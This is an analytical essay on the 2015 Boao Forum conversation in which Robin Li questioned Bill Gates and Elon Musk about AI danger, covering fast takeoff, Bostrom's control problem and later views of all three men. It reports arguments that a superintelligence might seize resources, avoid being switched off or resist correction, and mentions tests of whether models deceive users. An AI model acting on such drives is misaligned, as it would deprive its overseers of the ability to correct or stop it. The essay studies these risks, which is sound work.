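# Robin Li's 2015 Boao Forum conversation with Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the danger of AI

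## What was the Boao conversation, and why did AI danger come up?

On 29 March 2015, Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed Bill Gates and Elon Musk over breakfast at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference of political and business leaders on the Chinese island of Hainan. The session's official title was "Dialogue: Technology & Innovation for a Sustainable Future". Partway through, they discussed whether artificial intelligence (AI) might one day become dangerous. Musk compared AI with nuclear research, and Gates told Li that he shared Musk's worry.

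All three men ran, or had run, large technology companies. The Boao Forum for Asia's *Select List of Delegates* (2015), dated two days before the breakfast, lists Li as co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, Gates as co-chair and trustee of the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, and Musk as chief executive of Tesla Motors. Gates had given up the chairmanship of Microsoft, which he co-founded, a year earlier. Musk also ran the rocket company SpaceX. Li had worked on search engines in the United States before he co-founded Baidu in 2000. In Stanford eCorner's *Lessons From China* (2009), the host introducing him to a Stanford audience said Baidu was about third among the world's search engines, with over 70% market share. Li had a commercial interest in the subject he was asking about. By 2015 Baidu had its own AI laboratory, and earlier that March he had proposed the China Brain,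 a large state-backed research project.

The 2015 conference ran from 26 to 29 March under the theme "Asia's New Future: Towards a Community of Common Destiny". President Xi Jinping heads the delegate list, above the presidents of Indonesia and Austria and the prime ministers of the Netherlands and Sweden. The 5 March programme (Boao Forum for Asia, 2015) listed sessions on municipal debt, smog, shadow banking and the new Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The attendees were ministers, bankers and company heads, whereas until then people had mostly discussed the dangers of AI at academic workshops.

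### The breakfast session and its records

The Boao Forum for Asia later listed the conversation as "Breakfast 7", held from 07:00 to 08:30 in the Symposium restaurant of the forum's hotel. It took place on Sunday, 29 March. The forum's entry gives that date, as do the photograph captions in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* (Liu, 2015), which appeared that evening. China Daily (2015) also placed the breakfast on a Sunday. One online listing wrongly gives 28 March, possibly because it used American time, since the session began at 7 p.m. on the 28th in New York.

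Li asked the questions, and Gates and Musk answered them. 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015) calls it a joint interview, and Liu's caption describes Li as the host. An interviewer's questions are poor evidence of his own beliefs, so evidence of Li's opinions has to come mostly from other sources.

Besides AI, Gates and Musk discussed the early difficulties of building their companies, philanthropy, and the pros and cons of technocracy, or government by technical experts. When Li asked Musk how he managed several companies at once, Musk said he wouldn't really recommend it. Li also asked about driverless cars, according to a press caption in Erfolg Magazin's *Doku*. Musk answered, as Liu reported it, that mass production might be five years away if the technology was ready, and that lawmakers would have to allow the cars on the road. Even then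 the change would be slow, because the world had about 2 billion cars and built about 100 million a year. At that rate, replacing them all would take about twenty years.

A video and a partial transcript of the session survive. Seth Weintraub, who runs the electric-car site Electrek, posted the recording two days later under the title *Baidu CEO Robin Li interviews Bill Gates and Elon Musk* and admitted it was "not a great recording". The physicist Max Tegmark linked to a video and a transcript on 8 April. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER) did the same a week later, and CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) quotes Musk's AI answer at some length. Gates's remarks on AI start at about 19 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Emerj's *All Bill Gates' Artificial Intelligence Quotes*.

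The video and transcript are better sources for the exact words than the first newspaper reports. Liu quotes Musk as saying "the arms, the release of energy is a very easy process", which reads as if it had been translated from English into Chinese and back. In the recording, Musk says that releasing the energy is easy.

### Why the question was current

Gates and Musk were using terms that few people outside a small circle knew. *Superintelligence* means an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) only requires that an AI can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. People did not always keep the two apart. Boao Forum for Asia's *Ben GOERTZEL* (2017), a biography of an AGI researcher who spoke at several of the forum's conferences, uses AGI to mean machines with general ability "at the human level and beyond".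 *AI safety* is research meant to keep AI systems, including very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The term covers work on a driverless car's brakes as well as on machines more intelligent than their makers, but CSER meant the second when it reported the Boao exchange, and the context suggests that Musk did too.

Nobody had built an AGI in 2015, let alone a superintelligence. The best systems could recognise speech and images, and one from the London company DeepMind had learned to play Atari games. But progress had been quick. McMillan (2015) wrote in the Wired article *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* that five years of advances in deep neural networks (programs that learn from large numbers of examples) had put AI into everyday products. He named Baidu, along with Google, Facebook and Microsoft, among the companies hiring researchers.

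In October 2014, before the Boao conversation, Musk answered a question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by saying that with artificial intelligence "we are summoning the demon", a phrase that stuck. He compared AI's developers to the man in the stories who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Martin Ford, a writer on automation, called this "especially extreme rhetoric" in his introduction to *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), and pointed out that none of the prominent public figures giving such warnings was an AI expert. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but a less fair one of the worry itself, since some people in the field shared it.

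Much of the worry, in the form Musk and Gates gave it, came from *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom first describes ways that something might come to exceed human intelligence, including software and the detailed copying of a brain into a computer, without committing to a date. He then asks how long the step from human level to superintelligence would take. In a fast takeoff, it would take only minutes, hours or days, perhaps because a machine good at designing AI would improve itself, and the improved version would be even better at designing AI.

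Bostrom also holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have almost any aim, even a trivial one such as making paperclips. Most aims, he argues, would give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. If he is right and the takeoff is fast, the first superintelligence could do enormous harm without malice before anyone had time to correct it, so its designers would need to have solved what Bostrom calls the control problem beforehand. Critics have disputed the fast takeoff and have argued that people would notice and fix bad goals along the way. Musk was persuaded, and in August 2014 he recommended the book on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", about eight months before he made the nuclear comparison in his conversation with Li. Gates recommended the book at Boao.

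In January 2015 the concern about AI gained an organisation, a public statement and some money. The Future of Life Institute, a small group that Tegmark and others had founded the year before, held a closed conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". McMillan reported that Musk discussed an *intelligence explosion*, the runaway self-improvement that a fast takeoff assumes, on stage there on the first Sunday of the year. Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Shane Legg, an AI researcher at Google, also attended. The guest list mattered more than any single talk, because the people who worried about AI and the people who built it had seldom met before. According to *The Scouts*, a Metacast podcast episode that looks back on the event, the guests included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky,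 who had been warning about AGI for years.

The open letter that came out of the conference was much milder than talk of demons. Its signatories asked for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and said the systems must do what people want. An attached research agenda split the technical work into four problems. *Verification* means checking that engineers built the system correctly, and *validity* means checking that they built the right system, since a program can meet its specification and still do damage. *Security* is protection against outside tampering. *Control* is the ability to step in and fix a system that is already running. The agenda also covered nearer-term issues such as unemployment and autonomous weapons, which helps explain how researchers who thought superintelligence was remote could sign alongside Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

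Musk then pledged $10 million for grants in AI safety research, a figure that also appears in StationLM's *The Last Invention*, a summary of a podcast series. The institute was still choosing among applicants when Gates and Musk spoke with Li. Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, was pleased to report that Gates had called the programme "absolutely fantastic".

Gates had joined the public discussion only two months before. During a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 28 January 2015, a user asked him how much machine superintelligence would threaten humanity's survival. Gates wrote that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected machines to do many jobs before they became superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well, and he expected the danger to come a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand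 why some people were unconcerned.

Gates's answer was a short part of a long session, but the press seized on it. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed him to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and complained that the general obsession with superintelligence was getting "bigger, and dumber". Gates's view had changed since May 2013, when an Australian television audience asked him about AI. According to Emerj, he said then that it would take at least five times as long as the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted, and that humanity had climate change and other problems to deal with first. Kurzweil had predicted human-level machines for 2029, so Gates's estimate, taken literally, meant the 2090s at the earliest. Li was therefore interviewing Musk, who had been giving warnings for most of a year, and Gates, who had only recently come to share that concern.

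### The forum's own panel on AI

The Boao organisers had put the danger of AI on their agenda before they announced the breakfast. Their programme of 5 March lists a session called "Artificial Intelligence: Devil, or Angel?" at 09:00 on 29 March. Its description opens with Hawking's remark that AI could be "the best or worst thing" to happen to humanity, and Musk's guess that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", which comes from the same MIT answer in which he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. The organisers then asked whether AI would, for all its benefits, "get out of control with disastrous consequences for mankind".

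That version of the programme has no conversation between Li, Gates and Musk. It lists a "Women Leaders Dialogue" in the hotel restaurant at seven that morning, and the three men appear in that slot only in the later listing. So the forum was already using Musk's words to advertise a debate about AI when it scheduled the breakfast with him, and the debate began half an hour after the breakfast ended. Li may have raised the subject with the panel in mind, but it is impossible to tell.

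Baidu also had a panelist, Kai Yu, who directed its Institute of Deep Learning. His team worked on speech recognition, image search, online advertising and robotics, according to Boao Forum for Asia's *YU Kai* (2015). The organisers also listed Ben Goertzel, who chaired the Artificial General Intelligence Society, and Hsiao-Wuen Hon, who ran Microsoft's research and development in the Asia-Pacific region. The other three were Derek Aberle, president of the chip company Qualcomm; Yossi Vardi, an Israeli investor; and Zhao Yong, co-founder of the start-up Deep Glint. All six were still on the delegate list two days before the session.

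No published account of what they said is known. The closest source is Boao Forum for Asia's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which summarises a debate held a year later. Goertzel and Hon took part again, with four new panellists. Four of the six panellists expected AI to overtake human intelligence by 2045.

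## What did Musk and Gates argue, and how well do the arguments hold?

The AI part of the conversation was short. It begins about 17 minutes into the recording, according to Emerj. Li started it by reminding Musk of his demon remark and citing Andrew Ng, Baidu's chief scientist, who had likened worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Musk rejected the comparison and suggested nuclear research as a better one.

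### Musk's nuclear analogy

Musk expected a digital superintelligence to pass the human level almost at once and end up far beyond it, a scenario Emerj calls a "hard take-off", or fast takeoff. He compared AI to nuclear research, which can produce a very dangerous weapon, and said that releasing the energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He concluded that people should put "vastly more effort into AI safety" than into advancing AI. CSER quotes him as saying that advanced AI might turn out good or bad, and that the bad case could be "the equivalent to a nuclear meltdown".

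Musk told Li that he was "not against the advancement of AI" but wanted people to be extremely careful, and he accepted that this might take longer. Liu reports that he thought the direction was right but that "we cannot rush".

The analogy with nuclear energy assumes that a powerful AI is much easier to build than to control. If so, people who work equally hard on both will finish building it before they can control it. If an uncontrolled system could then do enormous harm, they should put most of their effort into control. That conclusion depends on the initial assumption, which the comparison with nuclear energy can illustrate but gives little evidence for.

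Even for nuclear energy, Musk's premise is only partly true, and it fits fusion much better than fission. Fission was contained first. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first bomb test, and the bomb took a huge industrial project. The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in 1952, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. Musk didn't say whether he meant fission or fusion, though "meltdown" suggests fission reactors.

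Musk also treated two dangers as one, a bomb that somebody decides to use and a reactor that melts down by accident. His case for safety research mostly concerns accidents, since better containment does little to stop an owner who wants the explosion. But people survive reactor accidents and learn from them. Engineers changed designs and training after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. If AI fails in that way, developers can learn from small failures and don't need to solve everything beforehand. Musk's argument depends on a failure so large that nobody gets a second attempt. The meltdown comparison gives no reason to expect one, but his claim about speed does, if it is true.

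Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can count, guard and inspect, while anyone can copy software. This is an obvious objection to comparing the two, but it makes AI look harder to contain than bombs, so it hardly helps someone who thinks Musk exaggerated. It is a bigger problem for people who hope to regulate AI the way governments regulate nuclear material. They could still try to regulate training, because the largest models need great numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, but the finished model is a file that can be copied like other software.

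Nuclear engineers also had a theory they could use to calculate the danger. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a sceptical talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with the question of whether the 1945 bomb test might set the atmosphere on fire. The worry was legitimate, because two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release 17.7 million electronvolts, but physicists calculated that the reaction couldn't sustain itself. No one can do a similar calculation for a superintelligence, because there is no accepted theory of how it would behave or even what it would be. A sceptic might conclude that the danger is too vague to plan for. Musk could answer that the physicists went ahead only after doing the calculation, and that people who can't do one have more reason to be careful. I don't think the analogy alone can settle this disagreement.

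The most practical objection is that safety researchers may need capable systems to study. In 2015 they had programs that played Atari games, and much of the work on superintelligence was philosophy and mathematics. Researchers later trained language models on people's judgements of their answers and tested whether models would deceive their users. They could do neither until someone had built the models. If "vastly more effort" had meant holding back AI until safety caught up, researchers might have had little to study.

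But safety research in 2015 could have grown many times over before it ran out of useful things to do. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two of the main groups in the field, at about $1 million each. Google had paid a reported $400 million or more for DeepMind the year before. Developers can also study each capable system thoroughly before they build the next one, which is compatible with what Musk asked for.

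Most leading companies have done something looser. *The prospect of accelerated AI safety progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls their approach "iterative empiricism", meaning that they press ahead and hope to solve each problem when they reach it. That is sensible if AI improves gradually, because today's systems then resemble tomorrow's and mistakes stay small. In a fast takeoff, researchers would have only days or hours to study the system that most needs it. So the case for Musk's ratio of effort depends heavily on how fast the takeoff is, and Gates said more about that than Musk did.

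### Gates's argument for a fast takeoff

Gates's argument, in the words that 33rd Square quotes, goes roughly like this:

1. Evolution has given people a general-purpose learning algorithm, a way of "taking experience and turning it into knowledge".
2. It runs on poor equipment. The brain is an "extremely slow computer" with little memory, people have to share what they know through "this funny mouth thing", and every newborn starts over without knowing how to walk.
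3. Nobody has written such an algorithm in software. Once somebody does, it will run without those handicaps.
4. It will also have plenty to learn from, because people have been putting their knowledge on the internet and so "building the content base for the superintelligence".
5. It will therefore be superhuman "almost as soon as" it is in silicon, and people may not notice when it is merely at the human level.

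Gates had long seen learning as what AI lacked. In an earlier interview with Scientific American, he said that researchers were making huge progress on vision and speech but were still in the early stages of "true learning", and had done all this work "without a general theory of learning". At the time, he called himself an AI optimist.

The last step also draws on Bostrom's view that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. If so, an improving machine would cross the whole human range quickly. Chess is a counterexample, at least for a narrow skill. A program called Mac Hack played in amateur tournaments in 1967, and it took another thirty years for a computer to beat the reigning world champion in a match.

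Gates's argument for a fast takeoff requires only that a machine learn as people do, on better hardware and with a library already available, whereas the usual argument requires a machine that improves itself. In October 2014, Musk had told an interviewer that the danger lay in a superintelligence "engaged in recursive self-improvement", as Emerj quotes him.

In Bostrom's account of the self-improvement version, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals *optimisation power*, the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it further. At what he calls the crossover, the system begins to do most of the improving. If optimisation power then grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two cancel and growth is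 linear. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from a reading group on the book, sets out Bostrom's case in ten steps. Its author thought the most controversial step was the claim that, if the ratio is already high before the crossover, either growth will be explosive or the crossover must be close.

Companies offer some evidence that recalcitrance does rise. Intel uses computers to design better chips, which go into better computers, yet Vinding points out in *When Machines Improve Machines* that Intel's growth has slowed as it has become larger. But a chip company still depends on human engineers and factories, and an AI that could do all the research itself might not.

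Gates assumed, without saying so, that the learning algorithm is a single thing that will arrive all at once. If it instead comes in parts, or in weak versions that improve, people will have years of partly capable machines before they have fully capable ones.

That is closer to what had happened by late 2026. Companies had spent about eight years training language models on internet text, and each generation could do more than the last. The improvement was fast, but it was spread over years, and no new algorithm led suddenly to superintelligence. It was also uneven. The best models could do mathematics and programming that most specialists could not, but they still made mistakes on some tasks that people find easy.

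Gates was still right about much of this. The internet did become the content base that AI learns from. Each copy of a trained model starts with everything the original learned, whereas a newborn has to learn from scratch, and developers can run many copies at once. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* notes that training a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. A company that had trained an automated AI researcher could therefore run a very large number of copies. The article also cites an estimate that going from AI that matches people at AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take less than a year.

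He was also right that people might not know when AI had reached the human level. He expected machines to pass that level too quickly for anyone to see, but they passed it at different times for different skills, so there was no single moment to notice, and people still argue over which systems count as AGI.

A defender of Gates could say that the record doesn't test his claim, because language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and so don't use the efficient algorithm in people's heads. The jump may still come if someone finds that algorithm. This reply is fair and can't be ruled out, but it makes Gates's argument much less useful as a forecast. The argument would no longer apply to the kind of AI that companies have built, and a newly found algorithm would arrive in a world that already had very capable machines.

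Specialists disagreed about this long before Boao and still do. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for a more gradual path. His 2018 essay on takeoff speeds defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano expected AI to change the world sooner if takeoff was slow, because weaker systems would already matter a great deal. He still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The years up to 2026 look more like Christiano's picture than Gates's, but they are weaker evidence about what happens once AI does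 most AI research.

### What Gates endorsed on stage

Gates said that his view of the seriousness of the risk was no different from Musk's. He said he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he praised the research programme that Musk was paying for, the remark that so pleased Tegmark. He asked of people who said that AI was not a problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

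None of that commits Gates to Musk's ratio of effort or to a slower pace. In an interview published on 21 January 2015, quoted in the LessWrong post *Bill Gates: problem of strong AI with conflicting goals*, Gates placed himself closer to Musk than to Google on the dangers of strong AI. He also said he was certainly not among those who wanted to stop AI or slow it down. He and Musk agreed about the danger but perhaps less about what to do, since Musk told Li that he would accept a delay.

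### What they said and did later

Musk had already invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious, and told CNBC in June 2014 that he did so to keep an eye on the technology. Emerj reports that in a joint interview with Sam Altman in October 2015, he named AI as a field where he might start a company and said that "maybe not doing something is worse". Two months later he and Altman helped found OpenAI, which at first planned to share its research widely so that no single company or person would control the most powerful AI.

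That plan conflicts with the nuclear analogy, because distributing nuclear fuel doesn't make reactors safer. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (December 2015) made a related complaint. Altman and Musk kept asking who would use a superintelligence, and whether it might be some "Dr. Evil". The post replied that if anyone at all could control the first superintelligence, that would already be far better than people had a right to expect. At Boao, Musk himself had worried about containment, which is a problem no matter who owns the AI.

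After leaving OpenAI's board in 2018, Musk kept talking about superintelligence in much the same way. Onstage with Jack Ma in Shanghai in 2019, he said that AI would be much smarter than the smartest human and compared people trying to understand it to chimpanzees trying to understand people, according to Shine. In March 2023, he and the other signers of an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That same month, he set up an AI company, xAI, to compete with them.

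xAI is hard to reconcile with Musk's call for "vastly more effort" on safety than on advancing AI. His best defence is the one he gave in 2015, that others will build it anyway and that staying out may be worse. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, the result is the rush he warned Li about.

Musk's forecasts have become more specific. In 2024 he said that AGI would probably be available by 2026, as NBC Bay Area reported. In March 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Elon Musk's latest interview* (2026), he said that AI had already begun recursive self-improvement and might do so without human help as early as the following year. He also expected the world economy to grow tenfold within ten years. According to a recent profile by CEO Interviews, he still describes AI as a potential existential risk and expects digital superintelligence to exceed human "biological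 compute" around 2029 or 2030. These dates are loose and refer to different things, but together they imply a takeoff of several years, whereas at Boao he had said it would be almost immediate.

Gates's tone has varied more. In March 2016, in another Reddit question-and-answer session, he again said that he agreed with Musk and Hawking, according to the headline of Hutt's *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016). But in January of that year he had said that AI with goals unlike ours was a risk to watch, though not a pressing one, and by 2018 he was comparing AI to "simply better software", according to Emerj.

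In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation, Gates wrote that machines might one day run out of control, but that recent advances had not made the problem any more urgent. Two months later, he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The two positions are compatible, since a danger can be very large and still some way off, and Gates had said nearly the same on Reddit in 2015.

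Since then Gates has mostly talked about benefits. Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think* summarizes his view that superintelligence is coming, that there is no clear way to slow it down, and that this is largely a good thing. In February 2025 he described an AI tutor that would understand a pupil's motivation as well as the lesson and notice when the pupil was struggling, according to Harvard Magazine's *Bill Gates on AI and Innovation* (2025). In his January 2026 annual letter, he named two main dangers for the coming decade, misuse of AI by people with bad intentions, including bioterrorists, and job disruption.

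## How far did Robin Li disagree?

On stage, Li expressed almost no disagreement of his own. In the recording, he asked only two questions in the discussion of AI's dangers. When he asked Musk about the demon remark, he cited Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars and Ng's view that the worry distracted people who worked on AI. Musk called the comparison "a radically inaccurate analogy", said he knew a bit about Mars, and offered his nuclear analogy instead. Li didn't defend Ng, and then asked Gates whether his view differed from Musk's at all.

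Li expressed no opinion of his own in either question, and 33rd Square's account of the session includes none. He quoted an objection from his own chief scientist, which may mean he agreed with it. But as host, he might have chosen it only to get a good answer from Musk.

### Ng's comparison with Mars

Ng had made the comparison about a month earlier, in an interview now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015), which links to it, is dated 27 February. Ng said that people might colonise Mars hundreds of years from now and overpopulation there might then be a serious problem, but that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He felt the same about AI turning evil.

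He saw no realistic path from the software he was building to anything of that kind. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas", and he cited translation as evidence. Systems that translated between English and Chinese had been trained on almost every parallel text in existence, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in some very different way.

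Gates began from nearly the same observation at Boao, that nobody had yet written the human learning algorithm in software. Ng took this to mean that human-level AI was far off, but Gates expected a sudden jump once somebody found the algorithm. They could both have been right, because human-level AI could be far off and still arrive with little warning.

In September 2015 Ng gave a more technical version to Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. He said that almost all the economic value of AI came from *supervised learning*. In this method, a program studies many examples of an input and the right output, such as an email and whether it is spam, and learns to predict the output for new cases. Ng called this "such a narrow form of learning" and gave it as one reason that talk of superintelligence was overblown. People also learn by looking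 at the world without being told the answers, and computers could do very little of that.

That gap closed much sooner than Ng's timescale suggested, partly for a reason he gave in the same interview. He compared AI to a rocket, with computing power as the engine and data as the fuel, and said that more of both had driven much of the progress, a view he called unpopular among academics. Developers of language models later found that a program can learn from ordinary text, without anyone labeling it, by predicting each next word and checking the prediction. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system translated Chinese news as well as professionals did, although others disputed the test. Ng was right that translation needed new ideas, but those took only a few years to arrive.

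His better argument was that he didn't know what to work on. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a March 2015 LessWrong discussion ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), thought this was accurate even for someone who had looked into the subject. The argument is also hard to answer by debating when advanced AI will arrive. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) gives the partial answer that many technical problems matter for both present and later systems, so researchers needn't choose between them.

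The weak point in the Mars comparison is that preparation may have to start long before the danger is near. Suppose it takes twenty years to learn how to control a superintelligence, and there is a one-in-ten chance that someone builds one within twenty years. Superintelligence would then probably be a long way off, but people who waited until it was close would still run a one-in-ten risk of being too late. Ng's estimate was "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", but he added "I don't know", so he did not rule out an early arrival. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion made this point about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose position was that uncertainty should stop people from being confident they had enough time. That position did not require believing that AGI was coming soon.

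Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attacked the comparison more directly in slides from January 2017 on the site of the Future of Life Institute (2017). He said it was as if people were spending billions to move humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". A longer version of this reply, quoted in *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey*, adds that Ng's analogy is convenient because nobody is likely even to try moving billions of people to Mars. DeepMind, by contrast, was already trying to build AGI in 2015. The reply works well against Ng's joke but less well against his complaint that there was nothing useful to do, because engineers know what breathing requires and nobody had a comparable list of requirements for superintelligence.

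Russell also mentions in his slides that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. Russell chose this example because the sceptic was wrong, but people who said that fusion power was decades away have been right for a long time.

In March 2016 Ng repeated the comparison, this time about killer robots, and said he expected robots to take people's jobs (Higginbotham, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, 2016). He left Baidu in 2017, and in 2023 he was still calling the threat of extinction from AI exaggerated (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023).

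### China Brain

Li's requests to the Chinese government that March show his own priorities more clearly. As a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government, he proposed that the state set up a national AI project called China Brain. It would include work on driverless cars, medical diagnosis, drones, the analysis of very large data sets, and robots for military and civilian use. The state would support capable companies in building a platform that other firms and researchers could use. According to Wan (2015), in *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes*, Li suggested that the government, and the People's Liberation Army in particular, should help make China a world leader in AI through "an open and market-based mechanism".

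Commenting on the project at the breakfast, Gates said it was "fantastic that China is stepping up to fund more basic research", but warned that a government had to be careful about how it structured its relationship with innovation. His example was Japan's Fifth Generation computer project (misprinted in Wan's article as the "Fifth General Project"). He said the Japanese had gone the wrong way by picking "some very specific goals and approaches".

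Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had launched the project in 1982 to build computers that would reason by formal logic, using many processors at once. The government spent roughly $400 million on it over ten years. The engineers built working machines, but by then ordinary computers had become so fast and cheap that few customers wanted specialized ones, and much of AI research had moved away from logic.

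Li had already partly answered this objection, since he wanted an open platform and market competition instead of a single government design. But the fields he listed were still goals. He sounded much like Gates in Dubai in February 2025, when he said "Innovation cannot be planned," according to the World Governments Summit's *Baidu's Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025).

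Gates warned about waste, not danger, and he welcomed the money, which fits his earlier statement that he didn't want to slow AI down. Musk's ratio of effort, however, implies that a national project should put most of its money into safety, and Li's list didn't include safety research.

Li had an obvious reason to stress AI's benefits over the risk of extinction, because he was asking the government and the army to back the technology and Baidu was likely to benefit. His optimism therefore shouldn't be treated as independent expert testimony, though his motive doesn't make him wrong. Ng held much the same opinion after he stopped working for Baidu, although he had AI businesses of his own. In 2023 he said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Since such motives are easy to find on every side, they are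 less useful for deciding who is right than for deciding which of Li's statements deserve extra weight, namely the ones that don't help him sell anything.

### What Li has said since

In May 2018, at a big-data industry forum in Guiyang, Li set out four principles for AI ethics. He said the highest was that AI should be safe and controllable. The others were that AI should give people more equal access to technology, help them learn and grow instead of replacing or surpassing them, and bring them more freedom. That October, Baidu became the first Chinese company to join the Partnership on AI, a US-based group that works on the responsible use of AI, but it left two years later.

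Taken literally, the first principle puts Li close to Musk. But "safe and controllable" can describe a driverless car that brakes in time or a superintelligence that accepts correction, and Li's business was mostly concerned with the first kind of safety. He also stated the third principle as a purpose for AI, while Musk and Gates worried that a machine might surpass people whatever its makers intended.

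In May 2024, Li spoke with Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. Li said everyone was shocked at how fast AI had developed, "but to me it's still not fast enough", according to KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* (2024). NBC Bay Area reported that he put AGI more than ten years away.

He also hoped AI would raise economic output. A country's output is its population times each person's productivity, he said, so with generative AI or AGI a country like France could have "the productivity of eight billion people". Yicai Global's *AI Tech Is Not Improving Fast Enough, Baidu CEO Says* reports this and gives France about 80 million people, which is somewhat too many. On those figures, the French economy would grow a hundredfold. Li pictured human-level AI as a vast number of extra workers, but he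 didn't go on to ask, as Gates had, what would happen when AI became more intelligent than people.

By November 2025, Li doubted the goal of AGI. In *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*, an interview that TIME printed two months later, he told Campbell (2026) that he didn't think about AGI a lot and wasn't convinced that there could be one model "better than anyone at every aspect". He said that OpenAI, Google and Baidu couldn't build one. Baidu instead trained its Ernie models for particular uses, such as search and the digital presenters who sell goods on live video. He contrasted this with an American view of AGI as a Manhattan Project, and said that China cared more about using AI in factories. He argued that even someone as clever as Einstein can't easily solve a problem without knowing that it exists.

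### Where the disagreement lies

Li's doubt about AGI rests on a very strict definition, nearer to superintelligence than to a machine that can do the range of work people do, so it doesn't contradict his forecast of 2024. It also doesn't remove the danger that Musk described. A system would be hard to control if it were far better than people at just a few things, such as writing software, persuading others and doing AI research, and a company could get the same result from several specialised models working together. The point about Einstein is sound for a machine that only answers questions, but much weaker for one that can read a factory's records and look for problems by itself.

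Li and Musk differed more plainly on timing. In 2024 Li expected AGI after 2034, and Musk expected it by 2026. Li was still much closer to Musk than to Ng's estimate of hundreds or thousands of years, and ten years is not long if control is a hard research problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes Russell's view that relying on the danger never to materialise is like driving towards a cliff and expecting to "run out of gas" first. The analogy assumes that the danger is real, which Li has given little sign of believing, and he would like AI development to go faster.

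The clearest disagreement is about whether safety should come before progress. Musk was willing to accept a delay. Li told Campbell that there should be guardrails, but that regulators should stay "a half step back", watch how the technology develops and then write the right rules. He said regulators who move ahead of the technology become, in his words, a speed bump, and are unlikely to understand a model better than the people who built it. He noted that the 2023 American call for a six-month pause had little effect in China, but added that China did have rules guiding new technology. He said Chinese companies often need permission before putting something like a driverless taxi on the road, whereas in some American states they can go ahead unless a rule forbids it.

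Li is more worried about jobs, or at least more willing to say so. When asked about people who feared for their jobs, he accepted that AI would put "downward pressure" on employment in the near term, in both China and the United States. He expected new kinds of work to make up for it later, and mentioned the centres Baidu had helped cities set up, where thousands of people label data for AI. His admission is more credible than his reassurance because he sells the technology that causes the pressure. Ng had said in 2015 that the threat to jobs was a bigger worry than evil machines.

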